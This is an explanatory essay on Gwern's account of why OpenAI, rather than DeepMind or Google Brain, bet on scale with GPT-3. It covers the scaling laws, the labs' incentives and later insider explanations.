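# Gwern on Why OpenAI Rather Than DeepMind or Google Brain Bet on Scale

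## What was OpenAI's bet on scale, and could its rivals have made it?

Gwern Branwen is an independent writer who publishes long, heavily annotated essays on statistics, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern asked why OpenAI had built GPT-3, then the largest neural network ever trained, when DeepMind and Google Brain had more money, staff and hardware.

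Those laboratories were DeepMind and Google Brain. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and had funded its research since. DeepMind was famous for its game-playing programs. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without studying human games. Google Brain was a research group inside Google, closer to the company's products. In 2017, Google researchers, several of them from Google Brain, invented the Transformer, the network design used in GPT-3 and most later language models.

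OpenAI was younger and poorer than its rivals. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and by 2020 people knew it for GPT-2, a program that writes text, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. It had no endowment and no parent like Google. Gwern says this is why its leaders set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that could take investors' money. OpenAI did have a rich partner, though. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI trained the model on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

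### Next-word prediction and scaling laws

Given a stretch of text, a language model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and changes the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the arithmetic done in a day at a million billion operations per second.

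Researchers measure the model's success by its loss, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A loss of 2.3 nats is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls very regularly as parameters, data and compute increase. They trained many Transformers, from fewer than a thousand parameters up to 1.5 billion, and fitted curves to the results. With enough data, a model with *N* parameters reached a loss of about (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar formulas held for data and for compute,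 as long as neither of the other two quantities limited performance. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into bigger models. Ten times the compute calls for roughly five times the parameters but less than twice the data.

Gwern used a version of the compute law that fits GPT-3's own training results:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

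where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Now suppose someone spends a thousand times as much. Since 1000^(−0.048) is about 0.72, the loss drops to 0.72 × 1.73, or 1.24. In terms of equally likely choices, the model goes from hesitating among 5.6 tokens to hesitating among 3.5.

People disagreed about whether that was a good return for a thousandfold rise in spending. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the 2020 result as both a foundation for predicting how models improve and a formal statement of diminishing returns, and both descriptions are right. A sceptic could see from the curve that each improvement cost more than the last, while an enthusiast could see that the improvements had not stopped.

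### The strong scaling hypothesis

A loss curve doesn't directly measure intelligence, but the strong scaling hypothesis links the two. As Gwern formulates it, once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

The argument for scale is that the last small reductions in a model's loss may be worth the most. A model first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to occur together. These patterns are easy to learn, and learning them removes most of the error. The remaining errors are in rare cases where spelling and word association don't help, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can answer a question. Getting such cases right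 barely changes the average loss. Gwern estimates that using "he" and "she" perfectly would save less than 0.02 bits per character. But to get all of these cases right, a model would need something that works like an understanding of cold and of death.

Size matters here because a network will learn a shortcut if one is available, and memorising thousands of sums is easier than learning to add. But a network cannot memorise every sum on the internet. Gwern conjectures that with enough data, and enough capacity to absorb it, learning the general rule becomes easier than memorising.

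Most researchers did not believe this. Gwern, who had been sceptical since 2004, lists several of their reasons and admits that the argument had seemed too much like a magic trick. Teaching a network logic might take more text than exists. Networks might have to be impossibly large before they learned more than surface patterns, or they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Abstraction might need a different architecture. Even in 2020, Gwern expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters.

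Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, also seemed to favour the doubters. A recent doubling of model size had raised the best score by only 1.5%, and Brown and colleagues recount that other researchers concluded from this that further expansion by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Yet a small gain from one doubling is roughly what the scaling laws predict. The two sides disagreed less about how much each doubling would help than about whether anyone should pay for many of them in a row.

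### What OpenAI built

GPT-3 took several such steps at once. It has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input). Its design is otherwise nearly the same as GPT-2's. On LAMBADA, it scored 76% with no examples in the prompt and 86% with a few, compared with a previous best of 68%.

GPT-3 was surprising because it could pick up a task from those few examples. The standard method at the time was fine-tuning, in which engineers take a trained network and train it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. With GPT-3, a user can instead type a handful of examples into the prompt (some English words with their French translations, say), add a new English word, and let the model continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021)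 notes that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2.

GPT-3's results were uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt scored 71%, while T5-11B, a Google model that researchers had fine-tuned for the task, scored 50%. On Natural Questions, a similar test with more detailed questions, T5-11B scored higher, 34.5% to 29.9%. GPT-3 also did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), thought the examples were more likely to help the model find relevant patterns it had stored than to teach it to reason. But Li calculated that GPT-3 could not have got its arithmetic results from memory alone.

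The loss fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern has it halving, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but those numbers are in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because Gwern took the base-2 logarithm of ten, GPT-2's approximate number of equally likely choices, while the 1.73 is in nats. In nats GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, which is also what the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of text on which researchers measured both models, the loss fell by only about 16%.

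The correction does little harm to Gwern's argument and may even help it. Gwern asked what another 30% reduction in loss would bring, if a 50% reduction had already brought so much. On the corrected numbers, GPT-3's new abilities came with a reduction of about 25%, and the formula predicts slightly more than that for the next thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI was betting that this further reduction would bring new abilities too. The scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's loss quite well, but Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what the model would be able to do.

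OpenAI's stake was modest. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. Li similarly estimated that training would take a single Nvidia V100 chip 355 years, which would cost $4.6 million at a rental price of $1.50 an hour. That estimate covers one training run and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. The cost was still high enough to keep Brown and colleagues from retraining the model after they found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data.

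### The hardware was already there

A few million dollars was much less of a strain for Google than for OpenAI, and Google had already paid for training runs of similar size. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of how fast training runs were growing, put DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero at the top of its chart, and Gwern reads the figure as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used only about twice that, three years after AlphaGo Zero. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), three models passed 10²³ operations (about 1,160 petaflop/s-days) before GPT-3. The first two came from DeepMind in 2017, and the third was Meena, a Google chatbot from early 2020. A LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021), gives a rough estimate for Meena.

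| Model | Built by | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | Google | 2017 | 0.089 | OpenAI |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | 2017 | 1,860 | *The Scaling Hypothesis*, from OpenAI's chart |
| T5-11B | Google | 2019 | 382 | Brown and colleagues |
| Meena | Google | 2020 | about 2,080 | alexlyzhov, converted |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3,640 | Brown and colleagues |

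These numbers are rough, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. If its figure for AlphaGo Zero is off by a factor of three, GPT-3 could have used between about 0.65 and 6 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 1.5 times. At any of these ratios, a company that had already trained AlphaGo Zero would have had the means to train GPT-3.

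A better objection is that GPT-3 was harder to engineer than a system like AlphaGo Zero, even with equal compute. AlphaGo Zero can spread its work over many machines that play separate games, whereas GPT-3 is one enormous network. By Li's count, its parameters fill 700 gigabytes at standard precision, and the largest single graphics chip then held 48, so engineers had to split the network into pieces and keep them synchronized. That is hard, and may have delayed a newcomer by a year. The objection is less convincing for Google, whose engineers described GShard, a 600-billion-parameter translation model spread across many chips, in June 2020. GShard was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each input and so needs far less arithmetic than a dense model of that size, but the people who built it knew how to divide a large network among machines.

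Gwern calls the wider situation a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power is available and affordable than anyone is using for AI. The history of the largest training runs fits this. By alexlyzhov's estimate, the compute in the biggest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, then less than once in the next three years. A chip shortage may explain part of the slowdown. But runs on the scale of AlphaGo Zero had been possible since 2017, and for more than two years nobody used that much compute to train a language model.

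There was also room to scale beyond GPT-3. Gwern guessed that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of $10 million to $100 million. The low end looks optimistic. Under the 2020 spending rule, a model ten times the size of GPT-3 needs about 23 times the compute, which would cost a little over $100 million at GPT-3's price. Google could easily have afforded that, though it would be a lot for a research group.

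The idea was also public. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early study of scaling in 2017, and anyone at Google could read the paper by Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020. Gwern wrote of DeepMind and Google Brain that "they have the hardware, they have the budgets, they have the people". They also had the Transformer, which their own colleagues had invented. The puzzle is why they still left it to OpenAI to find out what a very large Transformer could do.

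## How did Gwern explain the labs' different choices?

Gwern first explained the labs' different choices in July 2020, in a comment on Andy Jones's post *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Jones, a machine learning researcher, had worked out that large technology companies could already pay for a system a hundred times the scale of GPT-3. He expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects of that size within months. One reader asked why Google and DeepMind hadn't trained such models already, since the people there weren't stupid and Google had invented the Transformer. The reader wondered whether they had, and were keeping quiet about it.

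Gwern replied that they had nothing of the kind. As far as Gwern could tell, people at Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way some people at OpenAI did, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Dario Amodei, who led much of its research.

### From a comment to an essay

Gwern had been writing about GPT-3 since its release. *May 2020 News* (2020), an issue of Gwern's monthly newsletter, contained a section on GPT-3 that grew into *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The July comment became the core of the essay's "Prospects" section, much of it word for word.

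*The Scaling Hypothesis* is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, but that date is misleading. In "Prospects", Gwern mentions that a quarter of a year has passed since GPT-3, and later counts rival models as of 26 October. So Gwern made these claims about the other labs two to five months after GPT-3, having already seen that they had not announced anything similar.

The essay also includes material that is not in the comment. Gwern now calls DeepMind's view of intelligence the "weak scaling hypothesis" and explains it at some length, and adds the sentence "But I think they lack a vision." Both additions are about what OpenAI's rivals believed. A new passage on OpenAI's corporate form is about what OpenAI stood to lose, and it ends with the thought that OpenAI's people would "have no regret" if they turned out to be wrong.

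### The argument, lab by lab

Gwern thought Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation, apart from an occasional surprise from the researcher Quoc V. Le's group. He saw even GShard as practical, because he assumed that its builders expected to use something like it in Google Translate.

Readers of Jones's post debated this. One pointed out that Google Brain had taken only half a year to build T5, a Transformer about eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key part of progress, which suggests the lab had some interest in scale. Another reader doubted that Google had any use for GPT-3, which probably cost far more to run than the system that completed sentences in Gmail. Someone answered that a model like GPT-3 could produce better numerical summaries of web pages and advertisements, and that at Google's size this ought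 to be worth billions. If so, even a practical lab had reason to build one, and Gwern's point about practicality doesn't fully explain why Google Brain didn't. People there must also have doubted that a much larger model would be much more useful, or not have thought about it.

According to Gwern, DeepMind's leaders thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) would require researchers to rebuild a mammal's brain module by module, with parts for long-term memory, exploration, learning how the world works, and so on. Compute mattered because each module might be very large and expensive to train, but researchers would have to invent and tune each one first. DeepMind's leaders saw compute as, in a phrase Gwern quotes, "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms".

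Like the strong scaling hypothesis, this weak one implies that no special ingredient separates humans from chimpanzees or rats, and that a design that works will become more capable as it grows. On both views, a lab that built something as intelligent as a rat would therefore have done most of the work. The two views differ about what to do before anyone has a good design for each part. A believer in the strong hypothesis would scale up a simple, general network straight away, which a believer in the weak one would probably call a waste of money.

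Gwern thought DeepMind's projects reflected this view. Agent57, a program that plays 57 Atari games, combined many separate techniques in the hope that some would help. Much of the lab's other work gradually improved results on standard sets of games. When a design seemed to solve a hard problem, as AlphaZero did for board games and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind was "willing to pour on the gas". The large sum it had spent on AlphaGo Zero is therefore consistent with Gwern's account.

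By early 2020, however, the Transformer looked like a scalable design for a hard problem. GPT-2 wrote fluent text, and Kaplan and colleagues had published curves showing steady gains from size. By the rule Gwern attributes to DeepMind, that should have been a reason to scale it up. The weak hypothesis explains DeepMind's inaction only if its leaders also thought that predicting text was the wrong problem, or that the gains would soon stop.

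DeepMind was also in no hurry, according to Gwern. It had hired much of the available talent and had years of private code, and its leaders thought any competitor would need both to rebuild something as complicated as a brain. Its funding from Google was secure. Gwern expected the lab to continue this way for another decade or two.

Gwern attributes this view above all to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, but admits in a footnote to being unsure whether Shane Legg, another co-founder, shared it. In 2009, Legg had made predictions that Gwern considered accurate. He expected growing compute to drive progress in AI and put AGI at around 2028, and Gwern thought he had probably not changed his mind much. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern names Legg alongside Sutskever and Amodei as one of the few who had seen this coming. At least one of DeepMind's founders may therefore have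 believed something close to the strong hypothesis for a decade. If Gwern is right about the lab as a whole, that belief was not enough for DeepMind to bet on scale unless the people who set its direction shared it.

Gwern describes OpenAI's choice as a startup's bet on the scaling hypothesis as an important truth that was still a secret. OpenAI had published the idea in January, so it was secret only in the sense that competitors could read about it but did not believe it. If the idea was right, each model's new abilities would attract money to buy more compute.

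Gwern brings up OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary because of that cycle, comparing it to the Mozilla Foundation's subsidiary, which sells search-engine placement in the Firefox browser. Investors' money had to cover both compute and machine learning engineers, some of whom could command salaries in the millions. Investors want to see results, so OpenAI needed something to show before it could afford the next step, whereas DeepMind could work on its modules for years on Google's money. Gwern also cites a podcast in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that having less compute than its rivals kept the lab "small and focused".

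"Prospects" opens with a remark by Sutskever about why neural networks took so long to succeed. He said the ideas already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and, finally, the conviction that combining them would work. This is close to Gwern's own thesis, but it is weak evidence for it. Sutskever mentions supervised data (examples labelled by people), which GPT-3's training did not require, and he seems to have been talking about the image recognition breakthroughs of the early 2010s. He is also one of the people whose conviction paid off, and interviewers seldom talk to equally convinced researchers whose ideas failed.

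A footnote on OpenAI Five suggests that some of OpenAI's conviction came from having seen an earlier bet on scale succeed. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled people saying that existing methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had no chance at Dota 2. Even some of his colleagues had suspected that the approach was a dead end. To their surprise, the existing methods worked "extremely well" at sufficient scale.

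Gwern covered the other companies briefly, describing Tesla and Facebook's AI laboratory as uninterested and Chinese companies as harder to judge from outside. Gwern saw more openness to AGI in China than in the West, but also so much money going to surveillance and online shopping that other research suffered.

### Belief and incentive

Gwern gives two explanations without separating them. The first is that the rival labs believed scaling would not work. The second is that OpenAI had little to lose by trying a different method, because it could not beat DeepMind by using DeepMind's own.

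Two labs can agree about scaling and still choose differently because their incentives differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incumbent and a challenger both think a lab that stakes everything on scaling has a 20% chance of winning the lead in AI. With the usual approach, the incumbent has a 60% chance and the challenger has 5%.

| Lab | Chance with the usual approach | Chance with scaling | Effect of switching |
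|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Challenger | 5% | 20% | +15 points |

Only the challenger gains by switching, even though both labs hold the same beliefs about scaling. More generally, a lab that wants the lead should switch if its chance with scaling, *p*, is higher than its chance with the usual approach, *q*. These two labs will therefore choose differently for any shared *p* between 5% and 60%. In the belief explanation, the labs have the same *q* but different estimates of *p*. If *q* is 10% for both, and the challenger puts *p* at 40% while the incumbent puts it at 2%, again only the challenger switches.

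Gwern's incentive explanation includes the point that OpenAI would have no regret about betting on scale. If the scaling hypothesis had been false, OpenAI would have ended up as "an also-ran footnote", which is where Gwern thought it was heading anyway. The explanation also includes the remark that DeepMind would never "bet the company" on a moonshot.

But Google or DeepMind could have tried scaling without staking the whole company on it. The toy example allows only an all-or-nothing choice, whereas GPT-3 was cheap enough for a rich lab to try something like it as a side project. Jones guessed that labour had added $10 million to the $5 million for compute, and estimated Google's research and development budget at about $20 billion a year, which is $15 million every six and a half hours.

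Adding a side trial to the example changes the result. Say the trial costs the incumbent one point of its chance with the usual approach, leaving 59%, and reveals whether scaling works. If it does, which has a probability of 20%, the incumbent switches and wins the lead. If it doesn't, the incumbent carries on as before. Its overall chance is then

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.59 = 0.67

which is better than the 60% it had without the trial. In fact the trial is worth running as long as the incumbent thinks scaling has more than about a 2.4% chance of working. A real trial would be less conclusive and would not guarantee the lead, so the true threshold would be higher. Still, it would be far below the 60% needed to justify a complete switch. Incentive can explain why a rich lab did not abandon its own approach, but it does not explain why none of them ran the experiment.

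A commenter on Jones's post made the same point with different numbers. Another reader had asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back for the next few years. The commenter agreed that there was, but thought a company would be crazy not to spend a billion dollars on the 70% chance that Google was wrong.

Gwern argues that the rival labs disbelieved in scaling so strongly that they wouldn't even try it. Less drastic explanations are possible. One reader wondered how many people at Google could sign a cheque for $15 million, since at least one of them would have to believe in a large market for the result. If so, a lab might do nothing even if most of its researchers believed in scaling, because the few people with budgets were unconvinced. A rich lab might also prefer to let someone else pay for the experiment. OpenAI published its results, and Gwern concedes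 that competitors could have copied them fairly easily. Gwern also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's observation that scientists who know a problem has an answer are already about halfway to finding it, which is a good argument for waiting.

Belief and incentive are also harder to separate in real labs than in the example, which assumes the incumbent's 60%. DeepMind's talent and private code protected its lead only if intelligence had to be built piece by piece. If the strong hypothesis was true, a small team with a simple network and enough compute could bypass both advantages. A DeepMind executive who came to believe in scaling would therefore also have had to lower the estimate for the usual approach. Incentives can also influence beliefs. Gwern suggests that researchers who had spent years on elaborate methods would rather write a scornful tweet about GPT-3 than admit that their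 work was a dead end.

Gwern offers little direct evidence of disbelief in scaling, mainly machine learning researchers' scorn on Twitter, criticism of each OpenAI release from GPT-1 onwards, and the absence of any new dense model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG in the five months after GPT-3. The scorn shows what many researchers thought, but not what the people who controlled DeepMind's budget thought. The absence of larger models is also consistent with a lab waiting, or having started to train one without announcing it. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, summarised the argument in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He agreed that it was "a bit shocking" how few people took scaling seriously, but did not say whether Gwern had described DeepMind correctly.

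### What Gwern expected to happen

Gwern committed to several claims that later events could test:

- Neither DeepMind nor Google Brain had a model like GPT-3 under way. This is the most precise of the claims, because it concerns what existed in mid-2020.
- The rivals were too set in their ways to admit a mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". Gwern gave no date and did not say what would count as too late.
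- An arms race was unlikely. In the essay's introduction, Gwern doubts that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. In "Prospects" this is more of an open question: would any organisation treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, a rival's success so visible that it shocks others into a large and rapid response?
- The indicator to watch was whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" began to scale up models or continued to dismiss the idea. Gwern's list of usual suspects included Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Facebook's laboratory and the volunteer group EleutherAI, as well as DeepMind and Google Brain themselves.

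Jones and Gwern agreed that the hardware and the money were available, but Jones expected companies to act on this within months and Gwern did not. A quick response to GPT-3 would suggest that the rivals had held back because they were waiting for someone else to run the experiment, rather than because they were as stubborn as Gwern thought, in which case one more success for OpenAI would have changed little.

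A slow response would be harder to interpret, because people also put off things they believe in. One reader of Jones's post gave the example of traditional carmakers, which had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they could have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that these were the future. Gwern jokes about the same tendency in the essay, adapting St Augustine's prayer for chastity: "grant me scale & compute—but not yet".

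## Why did DeepMind and Google Brain hold back, according to insiders?

Gwern was guessing from outside, but several people who worked at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI have since given their own explanations. Almost all of these came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then it was clear which lab had chosen well, and most of the speakers had a company or a reputation to protect.

Three of the insiders were still at Google when they talked about this period: Hassabis, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. All three have since changed jobs. Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). In August, Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Dean left to co-found a company (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis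 steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

### What Hassabis doubted

Hassabis talked to Sebastian Mallaby over almost three years for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis gave two reasons for underestimating language models.

First, Hassabis didn't think a machine could understand the world from text alone. He reasoned that someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but not what it is like to pick up a glass. AI systems of the 1990s could store the sentence "a dog has legs" but couldn't connect the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis thought a machine would have to act in the world to solve it, either in a robot's body or in a simulation, which fits DeepMind's long focus on games.

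He already held this view about ten years before GPT-3. In the business plan he wrote when he founded DeepMind, he listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among some influential mistakes. The plan is better evidence of what DeepMind's leader believed than anything Gwern had.

Hassabis also thought there would be far too little text. He would have guessed that capturing everything people can do took something like 10⁵⁰ bits. The internet has roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³. He had expected the result of training on so little to be "pathetic", and was surprised that the text was enough to capture most of what people can do.

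These two doubts fill a gap in Gwern's account, because the weak scaling hypothesis alone could not explain why DeepMind left the Transformer alone after GPT-2. The doubt about grounding has little to do with scale, since someone can expect great results from a huge network in a simulated world and still see no point in training it on text. The doubt about quantity is closer to what Gwern described, as is Mallaby's report that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

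Hassabis now thinks language models pick up some grounding from the people hired to test them and give feedback. This may be true of ChatGPT, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 without such feedback, on only about 300 billion tokens, around 2% of the text Hassabis had in mind. His explanation for holding back is also fairly comfortable for him, since a scientific misjudgment is less embarrassing than underestimating a competitor, but the business plan makes it believable.

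OpenAI co-founder and president Greg Brockman had seen the same kind of rule-based language program as a student, but unlike Hassabis, he saw the problem as writing rules by hand, not language. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he recalls asking his Harvard professors about AI research and being shown programs full of hand-written grammar, which he thought would never scale. He had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and wanted what Turing proposed there, a machine that learns as a child does.

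But OpenAI did not start out planning to scale up text prediction either. Brockman says that in November 2015 the founders imagined an AI that would look at a screen and use a keyboard and mouse. Such an AI would learn by acting, much as Hassabis wanted.

### The market for chips at Google Brain

David Luan joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and led engineering there while it was building GPT-3. He then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. He described this in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, when he was running his own AI startup, Adept.

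According to Luan, Google Brain allocated computing power through an internal market, where each researcher had credits to spend on chips at prices set by supply and demand. One person's credits could not cover a giant job, so anyone who wanted to run one had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work for it.

A lab organised like this can turn down a project that would be good for it, even if everyone judges the project's prospects correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty researchers each have a project worth 1 unit, both to the lab and to their own careers, and that a giant model needing all of their chips has an expected value of 30. The lab would gain 10 by training the model, so a director who could assign the chips would go ahead. But if half of the recognition goes to the person in charge, the other nineteen share 15 units, or about 0.8 each, so each of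 them does better by refusing to give up their chips.

Luan thought Google should have given half of its AI chips to Shazeer, who had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke up anxious every day because he assumed that Shazeer, who he said "clearly wanted it too", was doing the same thing and would finish first.

Shazeer's statements support this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that predicting the next word had struck him as "the best problem in the world" because it is simple to state, the web supplies almost unlimited training data, and a program that did it really well could do pretty much anything. Gwern's argument for the strong scaling hypothesis rests on the same idea.

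Dean had believed in larger networks for even longer. He told Patel that in the early days of Google Brain, his team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network about 50 times bigger than earlier ones. It achieved a 60% relative improvement over the best previous result on a large image recognition test, and he concluded that Google should keep training larger networks. His belief was weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis, because a person can expect bigger networks to recognise images better without expecting general intelligence from text. Still, Gwern was wrong to suggest that Google Brain lacked believers. Shazeer believed in scaling up language models but did not control enough chips to do it.

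Luan's account has some weaknesses. His year at Google came after GPT-3, so he saw the market's effect in about 2021 and infers that it was the same in 2019. He also attributes OpenAI's win to focus and big bets, which he says he spent much of his time at OpenAI promoting.

Dean said he would "somewhat agree" with this story when the hosts of Latent Space asked him about it in February 2026. He added that he had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid for Google to fragment its people and compute. The memo led to the joint project behind Google's Gemini models. But the DeepMind models he gave as examples of fragmentation, Chinchilla and Flamingo, date from 2022, so his evidence is also about a later period.

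It is also a little odd that Dean, the head of the division, needed a memo, because he had once been able to assign processors himself. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation among four of Google's leading researchers, one of them recalls telling Dean in about 2012 that a project had run out of processors. Dean changed a number on an internal website and doubled the team's capacity. Dean agrees in the conversation that he had "superuser powers" in those days. Nobody seems to have used such powers to give Shazeer a share of the chips on the scale that GPT-3 required.

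Google did, however, find a lot of compute for Meena, a chatbot from early 2020. Daniel De Freitas had started it as a side project, and Shazeer worked on it with him. By the rough estimate given earlier, training Meena took more than half as much compute as training GPT-3, so the market cannot have made very large language jobs impossible. Google's researchers used that compute on a conversational model much smaller than GPT-3 and did not test the effect of size alone.

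### Prestige and the fear of embarrassment

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a blog post from around early 2023, former DeepMind researcher Jonathan Godwin assumes that the lab had the skill and resources to build GPT-3. He thinks it lacked a reason to, because GPT-3 did not look like the kind of achievement DeepMind valued. Researchers can check whether a program beats the Go champion or compare a predicted protein structure with the real one, but they had no comparable test for GPT-3. Nobody knew how long OpenAI would have to train it before the result counted as a success, and Godwin thinks question-answering tests miss what is strange about talking to it.

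The scaling laws gave OpenAI a predicted loss to aim for, but a lab can't announce a loss of 1.73 nats to the world as a solved problem.

Godwin also says that machine learning researchers looked down on engineering, and that reviewers rejected papers as lacking novelty when the main contribution was a working system. A lab that measured itself by papers in *Nature* and *Science* was unlikely to put a large part of its resources into a project that might not clearly lead to such a paper. He notes that few of the people who built GPT-3 had a traditional elite background in academic machine learning.

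Luan remembers the same prejudice from his time at OpenAI. The GPT-2 paper, which he helped finish, described its model in about a paragraph because the model was a standard Transformer. He and his colleague Alec Radford predicted that the field's veterans would hate the paper and ask why anyone had bothered, but they published it anyway. The prejudice was not universal, though. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award in 2020.

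Both men link OpenAI's different attitude to its weak position. Godwin says that people saw OpenAI as unfocused in 2019, and that it had something to prove. Luan worried that it was just a smaller Google Brain for people who preferred to live in San Francisco, and he wanted it to have a distinct technical identity. His solution was to choose a few major scientific results and do whatever it took to achieve them, whether or not the methods were new. This supports Gwern's point that OpenAI had little to lose.

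Google's leaders have mostly talked about a different kind of caution, a fear of releasing chatbots to the public. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2024 that the company had been "too timid to deploy" language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*. Shazeer had written a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Executives refused to release Meena, citing safety and fairness, and in 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas left to start their own company.

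Dean and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, defended this caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Gizmodo reported that they told employees that releasing such models too quickly could damage Google's reputation in a way that a small startup did not have to fear. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google employee, said in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Google's leaders always had public relations in mind while OpenAI hardly cared, and that Google would have kept the technology unreleased if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

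All of this explains why Google kept a chatbot to itself, but not why it didn't train something like GPT-3, since a company can train a large model and never release it. The two may be connected, because researchers have a weaker case for an expensive model if they expect executives to withhold it, but none of these witnesses says this happened.

Brin also addressed the training decision in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recorded talk. He said that Google "messed up" after publishing the Transformer paper by underinvesting for several years and not making a point of scaling up the compute. This is the plainest admission from anyone at the top of the company, though he risked little by then, with Google worth about $4 trillion and back among the leaders in AI.

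Later in the same talk, a student asked what would come after scaling. Brin replied that better algorithms had contributed more than scale over the past decade or so, and compared compute to dessert after the main course and vegetables. So even in late 2025, one of Google's founders regretted not scaling sooner but still sounded somewhat like a supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

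Doubt was reasonable in 2019. Godwin writes that it was "in no way clear" then that reducing a model's loss on internet text would produce the abilities people later saw. Even Gwern had expected the curves to start bending before models reached GPT-3's size. Luan says that Sutskever kept telling everyone at OpenAI that data centres would one day cover the world, but that the direction the lab had to take became clear only once results came in. OpenAI became more convinced as it gathered evidence, and some of that evidence, including the scaling laws, was not public until January 2020. GPT-3 came out four months later, so a rival that waited for the scaling laws before deciding would have had almost no chance of finishing first.

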